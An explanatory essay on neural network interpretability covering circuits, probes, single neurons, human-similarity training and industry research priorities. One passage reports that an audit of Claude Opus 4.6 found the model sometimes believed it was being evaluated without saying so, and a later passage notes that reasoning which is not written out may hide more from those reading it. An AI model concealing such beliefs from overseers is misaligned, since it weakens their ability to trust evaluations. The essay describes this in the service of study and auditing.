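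Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation φ can be as complicated as one likes. In one experiment they used untrained language models, whose weights were random. The task was to work out who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With a complicated enough φ, the models matched the algorithm for this task in 100 per cent of the tests.

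The problem doesn't arise if the translation φ has to be linear. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear translation could miss. Researchers therefore have to decide how complicated a translation to allow, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. This resembles Goodman's difficulty in ruling out "grue". But they also found that as a language model's training progressed, a simpler translation was enough for a nearly perfect match. So if a simple translation is enough, that seems to be some evidence that the network really works that way.

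Even stricter methods can leave more than one possible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They looked for circuits, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as components that interact across layers to produce a behaviour. They found that more than one circuit could reproduce what a network did, more than one interpretation could fit a circuit, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests. A network's internals, like its training data, can therefore be consistent with more than one explanation.

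### Narrowing the candidates

Defenders of interpretability may reply that an explanation can be informative even if others are possible. Suppose we find a shape direction using wooden thneebs and other wooden objects in every colour. We can test it on silhouettes, line drawings and furry thneebs. If the direction stood for surface grain, it should fail on a drawing, which has no grain. If it works there too, we can shift the drawings' activations along it and see whether the classifier's answers change as they did for the photographs. Each result rules out some rival explanations, and any rival that fits them all has to be rather contrived.

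Examining the inside of a network can also provide evidence against rules that its answers haven't yet excluded. A network that followed the thneeb quape would have to respond to an object's size and switch to detecting cubes when the object was larger than one metre. If designers find nothing in the network that does this, the quape is a poor description of how it works, even if nobody has yet tested it on a photograph of a two-metre thneeb. This doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who could invent a quus-like description of every component too, but it does help engineers predict how the network will behave.

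Some interventions don't need a probe for shape. Doshi and colleagues, who built the visual anagrams, also tested how vision transformers solve them. They picked a transformer that recognised both pictures in 61 per cent of anagram pairs. When they let each patch of a picture receive information only from patches one or two steps away, the transformer's score fell sharply, especially if they did this in the middle layers. When they allowed information only from patches further away, the score hardly changed. A transformer that had solved only 24 per cent of the pairs depended less on distant patches.

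The team also compared activations for different pictures, layer by layer. In the early layers of one of the best networks, a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces had more similar activations than two wolves made of different pieces. This began to change soon after the midpoint, and by the last layers, sharing pieces no longer affected how similar two pictures' activations were. In a ResNet-50, which solved 17 per cent of the pairs, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar activations throughout.

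This is some of the best evidence that a network can use the arrangement of an object's parts. The researchers knew exactly which pieces had moved, so they didn't have to teach a probe what shape is. But arrangement is only one aspect of shape, and a network could use it and still be wrong about thneebs.

Researchers can also check whether independent methods agree. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. This required no activations labelled with concepts, but the descriptions still had to be checked by other methods, because training rewarded them for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not for being true. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions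 indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so, and the team supported this finding with other methods.

### Does one neuron stand for one concept?

A concept such as shape would be easier to find in a network if a single neuron, one of the network's basic units, stood for it. Freiesleben doubts that single neurons stand for concepts. In a well-known 2017 study, researchers compared the regions of a picture that activated a unit with the regions where people had marked a concept. Even in the best examples, the regions overlapped by only 30 per cent, and the researchers counted a unit as a detector for a concept once the overlap reached 4 per cent. Up to 37 units in one network seemed to detect airplanes. In later work, removing units linked to a category reduced accuracy on that category by only about 8 per cent on average. Freiesleben would accept that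 single units stand for concepts if someone showed a network in which single units were active for human concepts and removing those units stopped the concepts from affecting the predictions.

Recent work makes single neurons look more promising. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits an older image network known for a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and warns that these percentages depend on what counts as a single concept. They also mainly concern what activates a neuron, which is only Freiesleben's first condition.

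Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, come closer to testing the second condition, although in language models. They examined what each neuron adds to the output and checked their explanations by switching neurons off. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so Freiesleben's challenge still applies to most single units.

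Failing to find a neuron or a direction for shape wouldn't prove that a network ignores shape. Duede (2023) points out in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that a model can represent something even if some of its parts don't represent any part of that thing. For example, physicists have modelled flowing liquids with points that move in steps on a grid, and most details of the grid correspond to nothing in a real liquid. A network might likewise classify by shape through many small calculations, none of which stands for shape.

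### Teaching similarity instead of definitions

Researchers can also try to change how a network organises pictures internally. In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a method that does this using people's judgements of similarity. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most image networks choose the cat because they give more weight to features such as background colour and texture.

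Psychologists had already collected millions of such choices, but for pictures of only 1,854 objects. Large networks that train directly on so few pictures soon overfit them and lose other skills. The method in Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, therefore begins with a "teacher". This is a large network that stays frozen, with a small added layer that adjusts its activations to fit the human choices. If S measures how similar the adjusted activations are for two pictures, the probability that i and j are the closest pair out of i, j and k is:

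P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Suppose S is 2 for the fox and cat, 1 for the fox and starfish, and 0 for the cat and starfish. The teacher then gives the fox and cat pair a probability of 0.67, which makes the starfish the most likely odd one out. The added layer learns to match both the most popular choice and how divided people are likely to be over each trio.

The teacher then judged millions of new trios drawn from about a million photographs. Other networks, the "students", were trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

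The team tested the student networks against new choices collected from 473 people. On trios of broadly different things, the networks matched the majority's choice 36 to 57 per cent of the time before training and 66 to 69 per cent after. Guessing would match it 33 per cent of the time, and a single person matched the majority of the others 62 per cent of the time. On finer distinctions the improvement was smaller, and the best network stayed at 63 per cent. The networks also became better at learning a new category from one labelled picture in 32 of 40 comparisons.

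Lampinen and Greff write that the students came to organise pictures by human categories without explicit supervision, but much of that structure was already in the training data. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose each trio by taking two pictures from one of the teacher's clusters and one from another, and they acknowledge that both this sampling and the teacher's judgements contained the hierarchy of categories.

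The method teaches categories that nobody has defined, although it doesn't teach shape in particular. In one network, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits, and training moved them towards other animals, whatever their outlines. To teach the thneeb shape, designers could show the worker a red thneeb, a blue thneeb and a red cube. If the worker picks the cube as the odd one out, shape matters more than colour, without anyone having to define either. But the choice would also fit the concept "has that number of corners", so similarity judgements, like labels, can leave it unclear which concept is meant.

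Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their networks ignore context and that similarity may vary between people and cultures. For example, a packer who sorts objects into moulded boxes and a decorator who needs something red would choose different odd ones out. They also warn against copying human mistakes, which is the same problem as the worker's missing corners.

### What interpretability researchers now aim for

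The two best-known industrial teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment (Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and explain how they interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less.

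This change matters less for the warehouse network than for a large language model. The warehouse network's designers can find out whether colour or shape changes its answers without explaining everything else it does. They would need a much fuller explanation to be confident that it uses no cue they haven't thought of.
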